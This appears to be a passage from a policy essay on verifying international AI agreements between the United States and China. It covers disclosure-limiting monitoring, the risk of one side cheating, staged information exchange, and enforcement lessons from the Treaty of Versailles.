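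Daley wants every system for monitoring AI to meet a standard he calls *filterability*. The system should keep the answer to the agreed question separate from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He reports that recent research on "minimal disclosure" has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks. That is progress, but it does not show that the method would work for a whole agreement, with thousands of checks and an intelligence agency trying to defeat it. No design could control what a government infers by combining the answers with what it learns from its satellites and spies.

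### What if one side intends to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that better instruments would not address the main problem, which is that China would join an AI agreement in order to cheat. American courts and officials would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not have to. China would then learn about American systems, and might slow them down, while giving up nothing. They also point to the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. Other governments knew Germany was breaking it and did nothing effective.

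Much of this applies to limits on AI rather than to declarations, since a lying rival cannot trick a state into falling behind if the state is free to keep building. But the honest state still gives away true information in exchange for false, and it may relax because it believes the rival's declaration.

States can reduce the first loss by exchanging information in small steps, with each side holding back its next item until it has checked the other's last one. They can also start with facts that the other side could mostly discover on its own. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favored inspections during the Cold War partly because Soviet officials could already learn so much from American newspapers and public records. Much about American data centers is also public today, so an exchange about buildings would favor Washington. An exchange about models would favor Beijing, because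 Chinese companies already publish most of their weights.

Governments can avoid the second loss by treating a declaration as a claim to test. A false list of sites gives intelligence agencies something specific to compare with chip sales, satellite photographs and the accounts of defectors. A state would find it harder to keep a lie consistent with all of these for years than to say nothing.

The Treaty of Versailles is better evidence about enforcement than about verification, since other governments already had evidence of Germany's violations. Daley suggests that states agree beforehand how to respond to a violation, for example by inspecting more closely or suspending access to each other's markets. They would also need to discover the violation before anyone finishes and copies the model.

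Dodge and Hochberg's argument is most persuasive for secret projects small enough to escape all of these checks. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller jobs, yet a few hundred chips can be enough to improve an existing model greatly. If one government declared that it had no such project, the other still could not safely cut its spending on intelligence or cyber defense.
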